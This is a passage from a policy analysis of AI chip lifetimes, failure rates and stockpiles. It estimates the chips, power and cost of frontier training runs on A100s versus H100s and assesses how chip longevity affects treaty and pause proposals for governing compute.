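| 5 | 6.1 years | 100% | 95% | 29% |

If chips last five years on average, the fleet loses 4% of its chips in the first year after deliveries stop and 44% of those that remain in the fifth year. Fewer than half of the fleet's chips would still work after five years, compared with half of a brand-new batch, because some were already old when deliveries stopped.

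With a constant 1% annual failure rate, old hardware is as likely to fail in a given year as new hardware. The two assumptions give similar results after one year but very different ones after five, so the uncertainty about wear matters most if production halts for a long time. The five-year average lifespan is probably too short, but the Delta records don't run long enough to rule out a sharp rise in failures later.

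Planned retirement could have a similar effect. If owners scrapped every chip at six years old, the fleet would lose 6% in the first three years without deliveries, 40% by the end of the fifth, and 100% by the end of the sixth. Owners are unlikely to follow such a schedule when they can't buy replacements, because a chip is worth keeping as long as it earns more than its cash cost. They would probably retire chips more slowly during a halt. Retirements could remove a large share of the fleet only if owners stopped earning money from their chips or if spare parts ran out.

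### What a frontier run needs besides chips

A total in H100-equivalents includes chips regardless of where they are or what they connect to, but a frontier run needs chips that can work together on a single model. To identify AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues generally looked for chips with support for low-precision number formats, circuits for multiplying matrices, and fast memory. They also required a single campus and at least 1% of the leading system's performance when the new system started up. If the record grows 2.5-fold a year, a cluster that matches the leader today would fall to 1% of the leader's performance in about five years.

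At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with two trillion parameters takes 32 terabytes of memory. One copy needs at least 400 chips with 80 gigabytes each, such as the H100 or the larger version of the A100, or at least 1,000 of the 32-gigabyte V100s. A large stockpile easily has enough memory in total, but when each chip has less memory, the model has to be split into smaller pieces and the chips have to exchange results more often.

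An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit training can double its speed advantage over an A100, which lacks circuits for 8-bit training. An old stockpile can still train models in 16-bit, but this takes more time or more chips.

Training needs more bandwidth than running models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes slow cables as a possible safeguard because they would let a cluster run models but not train large ones. Slow connections also reduce the value of a stockpile that its owners have scattered over many sites. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, points out that companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train over slow connections. If those methods improve, scattered old chips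 will regain some of their value for large training runs.

When a training run divides its work equally, the fastest chips wait for the slowest. A thousand A100s and a thousand H100s sharing work equally would reach only 48% of their combined peak speed, because each H100 would do no more work than an A100. Engineers can give the faster chips a larger share, but that makes the run harder to organise. A stockpile of several chip generations is therefore worth less for a single run than its combined peak speed suggests. Colossus avoided most of this problem because its H100s and H200s have the same processor.

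Training runs on more chips are also interrupted more often. At the rate per chip that Meta recorded during the Llama 3 run, a run on 146,000 chips would stop about every 21 minutes, and a run on 464,000 about every seven minutes. To reach 40% utilisation, either run would need to recover very quickly or continue without the failed chips.

### The same run on A100s and H100s

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers often keep such figures secret, so larger runs may exist. The number of chips needed to match it is:

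N = C / (F × u × T)

For a 100-day run, T is 8.64 million seconds. An A100's peak 16-bit speed is 312 trillion operations per second, and an H100's is 989 trillion. At 40% utilisation, one A100 would perform 1.08 × 10^21 operations during the run and one H100 would perform 3.42 × 10^21.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 464,000 | 146,000 |
| Power per chip | 400 watts | 700 watts |
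| Power for the chips alone | 186 MW | 102 MW |
| Power with servers and cooling | about 370 MW | about 205 MW |
| Electricity for the run, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | about $71 million | about $39 million |

The fourth row doubles the chips' power draw to account for servers and cooling, since an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts when its share of both is included. The A100s would need more power than all of Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues estimate needs about 300 megawatts.

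For an owner who already had the A100s, the extra electricity would cost about $32 million. Buying 146,000 H100s would cost $4.6 billion at the 2025 price in MIRI's draft (about $500,000 for 16). An owner with enough power but no access to newer chips could therefore still use A100s for a run of this size without a prohibitive electricity bill.

Finding enough A100s in one place would be much harder. According to Epoch AI, the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, had a combined speed of 8.2 × 10^20 operations per second at the end of 2024. That is equivalent to about 2.6 million A100s, and the run would need 18% of that number. Colossus had the most chips of any system known in March 2025, but fewer than half the number of A100s the run would need. A cluster of 25,000 A100s, which was large in its day, would take about five years to complete the run.

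The V100 has lost more of its value for frontier training. The run would need about 1.16 million V100s, while Epoch AI's total for the whole Volta generation corresponds to about 650,000. Even if someone could connect all of those, the run would take about 180 days.

With 8-bit arithmetic, the number of H100s needed would fall to about 73,000 if utilisation stayed the same and every step could use the shorter format. Neither condition is likely to hold fully, but even without 8-bit arithmetic, training would take more than three times as many A100s as H100s.

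### Chip lifetimes in proposals for a pause

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a set of proposals for new institutions, predicts that technical improvement will make chip generations "out of date in a matter of years or even months". This is a claim about value relative to the frontier. It fits the retention table well while the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year, a rate at which a cluster loses half its relative value in about nine months. It would not hold after a halt in chip design and production.

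*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* states in its notes that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years", so selling chips to a country has a fairly short-lived effect on what that country can develop. Chipmaking equipment could keep supplying a country with chips for much longer. The draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between treaty members but requires the treaty's executive council to agree to every transfer of manufacturing equipment.

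"A few years" is too short an estimate of how long chips physically last. If 1% to 3% fail each year, a reasonable guess for a heavily used cluster, between 86% and 95% would still work after five years. It is also too short an estimate of how long chips stay in commercial use, since clouds were still renting out A100s and V100s six to eight years after those models came out, although the individual machines may have been younger.

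MIRI's researchers base their assumed chip lifetime on the current market. That lifetime is accurate for how long a chip stays at the frontier, as long as the frontier keeps moving. But their treaty is designed to stop the frontier from moving, and it would largely shut down that market. It would restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for making them, and its executive council could limit how many chips the world produces each year. If those rules worked, g would fall towards 1 and chips would stay competitive until they broke.

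If officials underestimate how long chips last, the production limit could allow the stock to grow much larger. The draft says the limit should allow for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". Suppose officials assumed that chips last four years and let factories replace a quarter of the original stock every year. If only 3% of the chips failed each year and owners kept the rest, the stock would double in five years. Officials could prevent this by allowing one new chip for each old one destroyed. They would have the necessary records, because the draft already requires inspectors to certify the destruction of broken and surplus chips.

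The case for stricter control of manufacturing equipment still holds after this correction, because a factory can make new chips every year, while a stock of chips can only shrink. But a country that bought chips under the treaty and later withdrew might be able to train with them for most of a decade, so chip sales warrant more caution than they get in the draft.

Elsewhere, the draft answers the objection that new production will soon dwarf the existing stock by arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just on their share of the total. This is right for a treaty with a fixed limit on training. Ten thousand A100s at 40% utilisation could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about nine days. After five years of losses at 9% a year, the remaining chips would be a negligible part of the world's computing power, but they could still break the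 treaty by reaching that limit in 15 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the proposals and shows that they differ widely in where they set that limit. Four name a limit on the size of a training run.

| Limit on a training run | Proposal | A100s needed to reach it in 100 days | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 930 | 290 |
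| 10^25 operations | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 9,300 | 2,900 |
| 10^27 operations | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 930,000 | 290,000 |

Under the two lower limits, a modest stock of old chips would remain a concern as long as the chips worked. Under the 10^27 limit, a hidden stock of A100s would hardly matter, because almost nobody could gather and power 930,000 of them in secret.

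Neither of the two papers from 2026 appears to assume a chip lifetime. Barnett warns that the wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", and that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. His warning makes more sense if chips last much longer than three or four years, as the failure records suggest, though he does not use that evidence. If chips lasted only three or four years, governments that controlled new production could wait for the untracked ones to wear out.

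Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and estimate that on the order of a million have no known owner. They don't account for chips that have failed since, but this omission matters little for a short pause. Of a million hidden chips, 950,000 would still work after five years at an annual failure rate of 1%, and 640,000 at 9%. After ten years, 900,000 and 410,000 would still work, so a treaty meant to last for decades would need a better estimate of the failure rate than anyone has now.

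Older chips make a hidden cluster easier to find because they use more power for the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 MW if nobody is trying to conceal them. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. A100s use about 1.8 times as much power as H100s for the same work, so a cluster of A100s that stayed below 10 MW could match only about 5,500 H100s. In 100 days it could still perform nearly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the two lower limits in the table.
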